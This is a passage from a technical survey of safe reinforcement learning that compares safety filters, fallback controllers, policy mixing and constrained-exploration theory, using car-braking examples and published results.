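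Most systems have no such formula for $h$, so the filter simulates the base controller from the current state and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It also computes how the present action would shift that path. In practice it imposes a separate constraint for each sampled moment on the path. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, point out that the number of constraints grows with the length of the simulation, that together they rule out some safe actions, and that the method does not guarantee that any action satisfies them all.

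Rabiee and Hoagg replace the many constraints with one. They combine the margins $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into a smooth approximation of the smallest one,

$$-\frac{1}{\rho}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\rho z_i},$$

which always lies below the true minimum and so errs on the side of caution. A larger $\rho$ brings it closer to the true minimum but can make it change more abruptly. As the room shrinks, or as the constraint becomes harder to satisfy, their controller shifts smoothly from the corrected action to the base controller's action, and only the base controller acts once either runs out. They also show how much extra margin the filter needs to prevent the system from leaving the safe set briefly between two sampled moments.

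### The three filters in simulation

Kim and colleagues tested the three filters on simulated vehicles, with hand-written controllers in place of a learned policy. In one scenario a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway moves through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and starts again from the left each time it reaches the far end. The base controller takes the robot into a pocket in the side wall and waits there. The other scenario is a five-lane road, where the car's own lane is clear, the next lane contains a moving obstacle, and the base controller moves the car to an empty lane further over. Their results are averages over five trials with random starting conditions:

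| Filter | Hallway: time the main controller kept control | Hallway: reached the goal | Hallway: computing time per decision | Road: time the main controller kept control | Road: computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |

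In the hallway, the barrier function and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then left for the goal, because the search had found a later switching time that was still safe. Running the candidate simulations in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 milliseconds without changing its behaviour.

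On the road, the car could have stayed in its lane throughout, but the barrier function and model predictive shielding moved it to the far lane because the obstacle was about to block the base controller's lane change. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filter accepts or rejects the learned policy based on whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even when the policy would be safe if left alone. In the earlier simulation of a robot passing a disc, Gatekeeper also accepted many states that the other two filters rejected.

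Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned policy alone in every state where the barrier function does, except possibly at the edges of that region. Gatekeeper still inherits the weaknesses of the base controller and the model, and it needs longer forecasts. In the hallway it simulated up to ten seconds of the main controller and then twelve of the base controller, so it had to forecast the obstacle's movement up to 22 seconds ahead. This is easy in a simulation, but people in a real hallway are much harder to predict.

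### Keeping the learned policy close to the base controller

All three filters need a model of the system. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, do without one. They start from a base policy that chooses its actions at random around some average, and they require that the new policy never make any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} \le \alpha \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

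The probability of a particular run is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action and of each resulting state. The starting conditions and the physics are the same under both policies, so only the action probabilities differ. Over $T$ steps, the probability of the run can therefore grow by a factor of at most $\alpha^T$. Adding up all the runs that violate the constraint gives

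$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ is an upper limit on the base policy's probability of a violation.

Cloete and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ by testing, with the same reasoning as in the earlier example of 300 clean runs, except that their calculation allows for some failed runs. They ran about 10,000 tests on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard, and obtained a limit of 0.009.

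The factor $\alpha^T$ grows quickly. To keep it small, Cloete and colleagues had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run length to 21 steps. Even then, the bound on the violation probability rose from 0.009 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.1 at $\alpha = 1.12$, and reached 1, which guarantees nothing, at about $\alpha = 1.25$. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. For the bound to grow no more than tenfold in that minute, $\alpha$ would have to stay below 1.004.

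An $\alpha$ this small leaves little room for improvement. If both policies draw their actions from normal distributions, $\alpha = 1.12$ lets the average action move by only about a ninth of a standard deviation. In the test, this shortened the robot's average run by 2.1%. The risk estimated from 1,000 test runs stayed at about 0.025 while the bound rose to 1. A policy trained within the limit had the same estimated risk even at $\alpha = 100$, with runs 14.3% shorter. But at that value nothing guaranteed its safety in advance, and another policy, trained without regard to the hazard, had an average path straight through it.

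At each step, the method replaces the learned policy's distribution of actions with the nearest one that respects the ratio, which takes milliseconds. It does not work with a base controller that always does the same thing, such as full braking, because the ratio then allows no other action. Engineers would first have to randomise the controller and then test whether the randomised version is still safe.

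*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* does start from a controller with no randomness. It keeps the safe controller $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ fixed and adds a neural network to it:

$$\pi_\theta(x) = \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) + \phi_\theta(x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts. At the start the network's output is zero, so the combined controller is the same as the safe one. Near the target state, the safe controller always acts alone.

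The safety check applies to the training updates, not to individual actions. Ordinary training would change the weights by some step $\Delta\theta_{\text{raw}}$. The method instead takes the nearest step that keeps every safety measure $g_i$ at or below zero, according to the cautious estimate

$$g_i(\theta) + \nabla g_i(\theta)^\top \Delta\theta + \frac{\ell_i}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $\ell_i$ allows for the curvature of $g_i$. The computer doesn't need the gradient, because it estimates the effect of a step from recent updates and their measured safety. If simulated runs show that the new weights are unsafe after all, it increases $\ell_i$ and tries again. Each set of weights is then as safe as the last, by the same kind of induction as before, provided that the check catches every unsafe policy.

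That proviso is a weak point because the check covers only a finite set of simulated runs. In one small test, a network had to imitate a curve without exceeding a limit of 1.4, which the method checked at 64 points. In another, a network learned to steer a simple moving mass by imitating a deliberately harmful expert. It moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still bring the mass to rest from the states where the safe controller could. Both tests were simple enough for a modest number of checks to cover well. A car in traffic can face far more situations, and the method has no filter to catch mistakes on the road.

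### Mixing the two actions

Another approach is to apply a weighted average of the two controllers' actions. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{learned}},$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ comes from a controller that plans several steps ahead with an approximate model and respects the safety limits in its plan. The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state. A neural network then adjusts it, state by state, towards the value with the highest estimated future reward. In states that the system has rarely visited, the weight changes little and the safe controller keeps most of its influence.

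The experiments covered a chemical reactor, the cart-pole and two models of blood-sugar control. Over five repetitions, the method had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task. A standard learner that ignored safety failed in 19 to 99 of those episodes on average, depending on the task. A learner that added an unrestricted network to the safe controller failed in about 4 to 8. The method also stayed safe when the safe controller's model was moderately wrong. It began to fail on the simpler blood-sugar task when two parameters of the simulated patient fell to about three eighths of their values in the model.

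This is good evidence for those tasks, but the method guarantees less than a filter does. The rule for adjusting $\beta$ maximises reward and contains no safety condition. Tian and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mixture's expected reward can differ from the safe controller's, but this does not limit violations. They also prove that the best weight falls to zero if the learned policy becomes optimal, so the safe controller may eventually have no influence.

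Whether an average of two safe actions is safe depends on the shape of the set of safe actions. When the car is 35 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the safe actions form a single range, from gentle braking to full braking, so any average of two of them is also safe. Even an unsafe proposal can be mixed in safely if its weight is small enough. If the learned policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the mixture passes the test as long as full braking has a weight of at least 37%. At 33.3 metres, full braking would need a weight of 100%. The mixture that Rabiee and Hoagg use is safe because the base controller's weight reaches 100% before the system can leave the recoverable set.

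Steering is different because blending two safe manoeuvres can cause a crash. If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and too close to stop, it might have one second to move the 2 metres left or right needed to get past. Steering hard at 6 m/s² would move it 3 metres sideways in that time. But if the base controller steers left, the learned policy steers right and each has half the weight, the car goes straight into the obstacle. With weights of 75% and 25%, it moves 1.5 metres and still hits it. The car gets past only if one controller has more than about 83% of the weight. If the weight shifts gradually from one controller to the other during training, it passes through all the values that cause a crash. None of Tian and colleagues' four tasks involved a choice between two sides of an obstacle.

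In shared control, a person and a computer steer together. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), designers of assistive wheelchairs and other vehicles widely use a weighted sum of the two commands. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) warns that such a sum can take a safe input from each side and "blend the two into a collision", and that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports an automatic search that found such collisions in simulation, even with a nearly optimal human operator. The two commands sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle. The general reason, given in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), is that the set of safe actions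 in a cluttered scene is not convex, so an average of two safe actions can be unsafe.

A switch avoids the problem because only one controller acts at a time. Switching too often between left and right would also take the car straight ahead, but the validity test prevents this by checking where the car would end up.

### A fallback that guarantees arrival

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use a trusted controller for a different purpose. Their fallback controller is certain, or nearly certain, to bring the system to a goal and keep it there, though not efficiently. They want to use a learned policy for better performance without losing that guarantee. (They call the learned policy the "base policy", the opposite of the usage here.)

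Their wrapper, called CALF-Wrapper, relies on the critic, a network that many learning methods train alongside the policy to estimate the total future reward from each state. The wrapper stores a record $v^\dagger$, which starts at the critic's value for the first state. At each step it applies these rules:

1. If the system is in the goal set, the fallback controller acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's value is at least $v^\dagger + \nu$, where $\nu$ is a fixed positive threshold, the learned policy acts and the critic's value becomes the new record.
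3. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with probability $\rho_t$, and the fallback controller acts in all other cases.

The guarantee holds because the learned policy acts only finitely many times. The critic's value has an upper limit, and each new record is at least $\nu$ higher than the last, so the number of records is limited. If the critic starts at −200 and cannot exceed 0, and $\nu$ is 1, rule 2 applies at most 200 times. The designers also choose probabilities $\rho_t$ with a finite sum, such as $\rho_t = 0.999^t$. With that choice, the learned policy acts under rule 3 at most 1,000 times on average, which is 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. Eventually only the fallback controller acts, and it brings the system to the goal.

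This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate, and the wrapper needs no model of the system. Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated control tasks and report that it can perform well while reaching the goal as often as possible.

The wrapper does not enforce an instantaneous constraint, and Malaniya and colleagues say that it does not detect or prevent violations. In one of their tasks, an underwater vehicle should avoid a contaminated zone on its way to the goal. Crossing the zone only lowers the reward, so the vehicle can do so and still satisfy the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the fallback controller can reach the goal from every state, which is false for a car that may crash on the way.

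### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What engineers must have | What the computer does at each decision | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A safe controller and a verified region or envelope | Checks the state against the region | The constraint always holds, if the region is right and the switch comes in time |
| Model predictive shielding | A base controller and a model | Simulates one run | The constraint always holds, if the model is right |
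| Gatekeeper | The same, plus a forecast of the learned policy's behaviour | Simulates up to one run per switching time | The same, if the forecast is also right |
| Backup control barrier function | A base controller and a model with derivatives | Simulates the base controller and solves a quadratic program | The constraint always holds, if the model is right and the program has a solution |
| SPoRt | A randomised base policy and thousands of test runs | Finds the nearest allowed distribution of actions | A limit on the probability of a violation in a run of fixed length |
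| Weight-space projection | A safe controller and a set of safety tests | Runs the network (the safety checks take place in training) | Safety in the tested situations, and beyond them only if the tests are representative |
| Learned mixing | A planning controller with an approximate model | Plans ahead and averages two actions | No limit on violations |
| Fallback wrapper | A controller that reaches the goal from every state, and a critic | Evaluates the critic | Arrival at the goal, with at least the fallback's probability |

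A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so computing time is unlikely to decide between these methods. The slowest filter in Kim and colleagues' simulations took 28 milliseconds, and Tian and colleagues' mixture took 37 milliseconds on a laptop, including the training updates. The methods also need a model, which is harder to provide. For a car braking for a stationary obstacle, the model is a stopping distance. In traffic, it also has to predict what other drivers will do until the base controller finishes its manoeuvre, and for gatekeeper until several seconds after that.

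## What does a known safe policy buy while the learned policy is still training?

Most of the filters in the previous section rely on a model of the system that engineers supply. A learner that is still training may have no such model, so it has to find out by acting how the system responds and how unsafe each action is. Learning theorists study how well it can do if it must also satisfy the constraint from the first episode, and the answer depends on what it knows at the start.

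### Why the first episode needs outside knowledge

Suppose a car is heading for a wall and its brake and accelerator pedals are unmarked. The wall is so close that pressing the wrong pedal once means a crash. A learner with no data cannot know which pedal is which. If it always presses the left one, it crashes in every car that has the brake on the right, and if it picks at random, it crashes half the time. A better algorithm would not help without that information. Huang and colleagues make the same point about learners in general.

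Theorists therefore assume the missing fact. In Shi and colleagues' version, the learner trains for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, all starting from the same state. Even a deterministic policy can end up in different states, because the system may behave randomly. A policy's *subgraph* is the set of all states it could reach, together with the action it takes in each. A subgraph is safe if every possible transition in it keeps the cost within the limit $\bar c$. Shi and colleagues assume a *known seed safe subgraph*, which means that the learner starts with one safe subgraph and knows the cost of one transition in it at each step.

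For a car that always starts 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the seed could be the list of gaps and speeds it passes through under full braking, each paired with the instruction "brake fully". A safety filter needs more, because its base controller has to recover from every state in which the learned policy might hand over control, not only the states that the safe policy reaches from the start.

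To get beyond the seed, the learner needs a way to judge unfamiliar actions before it tries them. Shi and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-NEW, first runs a number of episodes entirely inside the seed subgraph to gather data. Before each later episode it works backwards from the last step and lists the actions that pass two tests:

1. The highest plausible cost of the action, over all the next states it could lead to, is within the limit.
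2. Every one of those next states has at least one listed action of its own.

The algorithm computes a cautious estimate of the viability kernel. The estimate is small at first, because most costs are still uncertain, and it grows as measurements accumulate. Among the listed actions, the algorithm favours those with a high estimated reward and adds a bonus for uncertain ones, since a learner that only repeated the seed would never find anything better. Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-p$, every step of every episode respects the limit. The designer chooses $p$, which allows for the chance that noisy cost measurements mislead the learner.

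### The learner must also know what could happen next

Both tests use the set of all next states an action could lead to. Shi and colleagues assume that the learner knows this set in advance for each action, though not how likely each state is, so LSVI-NEW does not learn it. In the car example, engineers would have to tell the learner that braking on a cold morning can end in a skid, but not how often it does.

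They argue that learning fails without this knowledge, whichever way the learner errs. If it leaves the skid off the list, it may brake where a skid would cause a crash. If it lists a dangerous state that the action never leads to, it will avoid the action forever. If that action is the best one, the learner loses reward in every episode.

Shi and colleagues need two further conditions for their guarantee on reward. First, intermediate choices must be available between the known safe choice and any other, so that the learner can approach unfamiliar behaviour gradually. Second, rewards and later states must change gradually as the choice changes, since otherwise a choice very close to the best one could still earn far less. Choosing how hard to brake fits both conditions reasonably well, but choosing which side to pass an obstacle on does not, because a small change in steering decides which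 side the car ends up on.

### A safe policy that exists and a safe policy that the learner knows

Many papers assume only that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one that meets every constraint with some margin. Optimisation theorists call this assumption *Slater's condition*. Li and colleagues (2026), who study learning with several objectives, distinguish it from the stronger assumption that the learner knows such a policy and its costs. In the example with two pedals, a safe policy exists because one pedal is the brake, but that doesn't help a learner that cannot tell which pedal it is.

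The *safety slack* is the margin $\tau - c_{\text{safe}}$ between the limit $\tau$ and the safe policy's cost $c_{\text{safe}}$. The earlier collision constraint has a limit of 0 and costs cannot be negative, so even a perfect base controller leaves no slack. Results that depend on slack therefore need a graded cost, such as one that rises as the car gets closer to the obstacle, with a limit the car reaches before contact.

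Slack matters because the learner uses it up when it explores. Li and colleagues' algorithm tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to follow the known safe policy or a new one. If $u$ is the highest plausible cost of the new policy and $u$ exceeds the limit, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

$$\psi = \frac{u-\tau}{u-c_{\text{safe}}}.$$

The learner runs the safe policy with probability $\psi$, which is just large enough to bring the average of the two costs down to the limit $\tau$. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safe policy has a cost of 0.05, and the upper bound $u$ on the new policy's cost is 1. Then $\psi$ is about 0.947, and the learner tries the new policy in one episode out of 19. If the safe policy's cost is 0.075, which halves the slack, that falls to one episode out of 37. As the learner gathers data, $u$ falls, and once it is below the limit the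 safe policy is no longer needed.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm executes has zero violation, but this guarantee limits only the expected cost, averaged over the coin toss that chooses between the safe policy and the new one. Their first new policy chooses its actions uniformly at random. A car that learned this way would press its pedals at random on about one drive in 19, and the average over all drives would still respect the limit. Shi and colleagues' constraint does not allow this, because it applies to every possible transition.

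### What the slack costs in learning time

*Regret* measures how much reward the learner gives up while it learns:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the expected total reward per episode of the best safe policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy in episode $k$. Shi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, LSVI-NEW has a regret of at most about

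$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a transition, since their model treats probabilities and costs as weighted sums of $d$ known features. The slack term $\Delta_c$ is the limit minus the highest known cost along the seed, minus an allowance for how much an action's cost can vary with the next state. Because the total grows with $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks as training goes on. Four times as many episodes halve it.

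They also prove a lower bound, which holds for every safe algorithm on the hardest problems of this kind. Leaving out constants, the regret is at least

$$\max\left\{dH\sqrt{K},\ \frac{H}{\Delta_c^2}\right\}.$$

The quantity $dH\sqrt K$ is the price of learning an unknown system, and a learner without any safety constraint pays it too. The quantity $H/\Delta_c^2$ is the price of small slack. With the constants from their theorem, and with $d=2$, $H=10$ and $K=100{,}000$, the numbers are as follows:

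| Slack $\Delta_c$ | Price of learning | Price of small slack | Least possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 280 | 42 | 280 |
| 0.05 | 280 | 167 | 280 |
| 0.025 | 280 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.0125 | 280 | 2,667 | 2,667 |

Each halving of the slack quadruples the price of small slack, which overtakes the price of learning somewhere between 0.05 and 0.025.

The square arises because measurements are noisy, and the number needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the distance between them. The proof compares two nearly identical systems that contain the same tempting action, whose cost is $\Delta_c$ above the limit in one system and $\Delta_c$ below it in the other. The proof counts measurements of that action, which a strictly safe learner could not take in the system where it is unsafe, so the proof explains the scaling better than it describes how such a learner behaves.

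A base controller that only just meets the safety constraint is safe to run, but learning from it is slow. Small differences between controllers can have a large effect. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle and starts 40 metres away at 20 m/s. A base controller that brakes at 6 m/s² stops with 6.7 metres left, a slack of 4.7 metres. One that brakes at 5.6 m/s² stops with 4.3 metres left, a slack of 2.3 metres. Braking 7% less hard halves the slack and roughly quadruples the slowdown in learning.

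How much this matters in practice is less certain, because the two bounds are far apart. In the table, a perfect policy could earn at most a million points, so even a regret of 2,667 is under 0.3% of that. The regret that small slack adds to the lower bound also does not grow with $K$, whereas in the upper bound $1/\Delta_c$ multiplies the part that does. In the same example, no policy can earn more than 10 points per episode, so the upper bound guarantees nothing until it falls below 10 points times the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 8 million episodes with a slack of 0.1 and 32 million with a slack of 0.05. Shi and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis can narrow the gap in $H$ and $d$.

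Huang and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion for a related task, in which the learner first explores without reward and must later find a good policy for whatever reward it receives. Their method, SWEET, starts with the known baseline and slight random variations of it. Once the baseline's estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, is clearly below the limit, SWEET widens the search to every policy whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit, and always picks the one with the most uncertain estimates. They prove that this needs no more exploration than the best methods without a constraint, up to constant factors. But the proof assumes that the slack stays above a fixed minimum, so it is of little use for a baseline that barely complies.

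### Learning without a safe policy

Wei, Liu and Ying (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the assumption of a known safe policy and accept violations. They assume that every state has at least one safe action, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action

$$a = \arg\max_a\left\{Q(x,a) - Z\,\max\big(\hat g(x,a),\,0\big)\right\},$$

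where $Q(x,a)$ is an optimistic estimate of the future reward of action $a$ in state $x$, and $\hat g(x,a)$ is the lowest plausible cost, with positive values counting as violations. The penalty $Z$ rises with every violation and is never smaller than the number of the current episode.

LSVI-NEW avoids an action until the data show that it is safe, whereas LSVI-AE treats an action as safe until the data show otherwise. The LSVI-AE learner therefore tries doubtful actions early, quickly finds out which ones are harmful, and is penalized more and more heavily for repeating them. Wei and colleagues call this aggressive exploration. They prove that the total violation grows at most as fast as $H\sqrt{dK}$ when costs are weighted sums of $d$ features, again leaving out logarithms. They also prove that on some problems every algorithm without prior knowledge has an expected total violation of at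 least the order of $\sqrt{HK}$.

Growth with $\sqrt K$ means that violations become rarer but never stop. A learner with 100 violations in its first 1,000 episodes would have about 200 after 4,000 and 1,000 after 100,000. This may be acceptable for advertising software that sometimes overspends, but 1,000 collisions are unacceptable for a car, even spread over 100,000 episodes.

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and slips sideways on one move in ten. Over 1,000 episodes, it earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored the hazards, but hit them much less often. A standard method whose penalty can fall again after safe steps made little progress towards the goal.

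Wei and colleagues' bound on regret is smaller than Shi and colleagues' by a factor of $H/\Delta_c$, which is 100 for ten steps and a slack of 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in their details, but it makes sense that a learner allowed to violate the constraints can learn faster. In these results, the known safe policy prevents violations but does not speed up learning.

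Wei and colleagues' problem is also easier than driving in one respect, because every state has a safe action and a mistake at one step therefore never forces a violation at the next. This assumption does not hold for the car 24 metres from the obstacle.

### When the learner knows only part of the answer

Li and colleagues analyze learning with partial knowledge. If the learner knows the safe policy and its costs, no violations occur, and the gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. The bound on this gap is also proportional to $1/(\tau-c_{\text{safe}})^2$, where $\tau-c_{\text{safe}}$ is the slack. Halving the slack can therefore quadruple the gap, and offsetting that increase would take 16 times as many episodes.

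If the safe policy is known but its costs are not, the learner can estimate them by running the policy repeatedly until the measured slack is clearly larger than the measurement error. It then explores using a deliberately high estimate of the costs, still without violations. For a single constraint that applies at one step, a million planned episodes and a 1% allowance for error, Li and colleagues' formula gives at most about 16,000 measuring episodes when the slack is 0.1 and 63,000 when it is 0.05. Knowing the policy but not its costs is probably the case closest to practice, since engineers with a trusted controller know that it works but have rarely measured its slack.

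If a strictly safe policy is known to exist but hasn't been found, the learner has to search for one and may violate the constraints while doing so. One algorithm looks for policies that lower a weighted average of the costs, while another keeps shifting weight towards the constraints with the least slack, meaning the least room between cost and limit. When the recorded costs show enough slack, the search ends, and the learner's safe policy is a random choice among all the policies it has tried. The average cost of this mixture is below the limit, although some of the early policies in it may have been unsafe.

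From then on, every policy that the algorithm executes meets the constraints, so the total violation stops growing. It can still be large, because Li and colleagues' proof requires a search of the order of $H^4S^2A/\varrho^2$ episodes for a system with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where $\varrho$ is the largest slack that any policy achieves. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 0.1, that is about 40 billion episodes before constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case figure, so a real search could be much shorter.

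This result does not contradict Wei and colleagues' proof that violations must grow with $\sqrt K$. Li and colleagues assume a fixed amount of slack and limit average costs, while Wei and colleagues assume no slack and add up the excess at every state the learner visits.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy as fallback and guide

These algorithms come with strong theorems but suit small or highly structured problems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks and a real vehicle. Its method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious *prior policy*. Unlike a hand-built base controller, the prior is trained in a simulator or on recorded data, with an extra penalty wherever the simulator or the data might be wrong. The constraint is cumulative and requires the expected discounted cost of an episode to stay within a budget $B$.

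The learner trains several neural networks to predict how the system moves. Where the networks disagree, it treats the prediction as uncertain. SOOPER uses this to make a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then leaving everything to the prior:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)\right].$$

In this formula, $c$ is the predicted cost, $\sigma$ the disagreement between the networks, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\lambda$ a weight that sets how much uncertainty counts as cost.

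The switching test adds this estimate to the cost that the episode has already run up, $C_{<t}$. The learned policy acts at step $t$ only if

$$C_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < B.$$

If the estimated total cost exceeds the budget, the prior takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. Suppose the budget is 10 and the costs so far add up to 4. The prior would add another 3 after the proposed action, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the learned policy may act. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the prior would take over. After more training, the networks agree more closely and the penalty falls, so the same action is allowed.

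The safety proof uses the same induction as the earlier proof for the shield, with unspent budget in place of braking distance. Each time the learned policy passes the test, enough budget remains to hand over to the prior at the next step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true system lies within the range of the networks' predictions, and that the prior incurs no more cost than the best safe policy from any state. The second assumption is demanding for a policy that came from a simulator.

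SOOPER trains the new policy in a simulation built from its own networks. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching test would have handed control to the prior, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. If the prior would earn 30 and a safe route would earn 50, the learner does better by finding that route. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which improves the networks and so relaxes the test. Wendl and colleagues trained a version without the early endings on two tasks, and it kept accumulating high costs because its training included no signal of when it was relying on the prior. With the early endings, switches to the prior became less frequent.

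They also bound the regret over $N$ episodes to order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the system in that time. This guarantees that the average loss per episode vanishes only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires fairly smooth and predictable dynamics. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy, so performance during training could be arbitrarily poor.

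### An emergency stop in every state

Some theories assume that the learner can escape danger at any moment, which removes the question of when to hand control to the safe policy. Wendl and colleagues criticise MASE, a method by Wachi and colleagues, for relying on an "emergency stop" action that can in effect stop time in any state. A car with such an action could drive at 20 m/s to within a metre of an obstacle and then stop instantly. Every state that satisfies the constraint would be recoverable, so the learner would never need to look ahead.

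Wei and colleagues describe an algorithm by Amani and colleagues that makes a milder assumption, that every state has a known safe action. That action does not stop time, but it also ensures that no state makes a violation unavoidable. SOOPER has no such action. Its prior policy must steer the real system out of trouble with ordinary controls and may incur safety costs on the way, so the switching test has to hand control to the prior while the remaining budget still covers those costs.

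An emergency stop may be a fair approximation of an immediately safe action for a slow robot arm. A moving car has no comparable action, so an algorithm that needs one would have to treat stopping as a manoeuvre lasting several seconds.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a model race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each prior under slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then continued training under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the budget. It remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum control input, although the theory assumes a simpler kind of noise.

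SOOPER also trained a policy directly on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and the prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, training roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. A second experiment gave a similar result with a prior trained only on 25,000 time steps recorded from the real car.

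This is better evidence than simulation alone, because the delays and randomness were real. But the penalty for touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle bump added little, and the limit applied only to the total. The experiment shows that a learner can improve on real hardware while limiting the damage, which is a weaker result than never touching a tyre.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues tested a known policy's value as a fallback separately from its value as a starting point for the new policy. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards. The goal had half the radius of the one the prior had learned to reach, which made it harder to find. The fallback was either the prior or a hand-written controller that brakes, and the new policy started either as a copy of the prior or from scratch. Starting from the prior, the robot with the braking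 fallback respected the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Starting from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. On this task the prior helped most as a starting point, so engineers whose only trusted controller is a brake would need another source for the initial policy.

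## Is a policy trained with a fallback safe without it?

A policy trained with a safety filter may complete a million steps without an accident, but that record results from the combined behavior of the policy and the filter. Without the filter, the policy may crash immediately, because it may never have needed to learn to brake.

### How a filter hides the danger

When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 metres from the obstacle, the barrier filter requires braking of at least 4.5 m/s². The learned policy might propose accelerating at 2 m/s², coasting, or braking at 2 m/s². In each case the car brakes at 4.5 m/s², ends up in the same state and earns the same reward, so the learner cannot learn that accelerating was the worst of the three. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A filter that switches to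 the base controller has the same effect, because the executed action then does not depend on the policy (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026).

Training can even favour the dangerous proposal. Suppose the policy is rewarded for covering ground quickly and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A policy that always proposes full acceleration then reaches every point on the road at the highest speed the filter allows, so no other policy earns more. Without the filter, a car following this policy from 40 metres away at 20 m/s hits the obstacle 1.8 seconds later at about 24 m/s.

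This does no harm while the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can perform as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter replaces only the actions that would take the system out of the viability kernel, so the learner loses only options that no safe policy could use. But the theorem covers the policy only when it runs through the same filter. For a filter built on a particular base controller, the same argument shows that the policy can perform as well as the best one that stays in the recoverable set.

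Some recent methods rely on this division of labour. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and deploys the policy and filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid needless overrides by that filter.

### Teaching the policy to avoid interventions

If the policy has to be safe alone, training must make the difference between good and bad proposals visible. The most common remedy is to subtract points for interventions. A fixed penalty tells the learner that all three of the car's proposals were bad, but not which was worst. A penalty proportional to the correction does:

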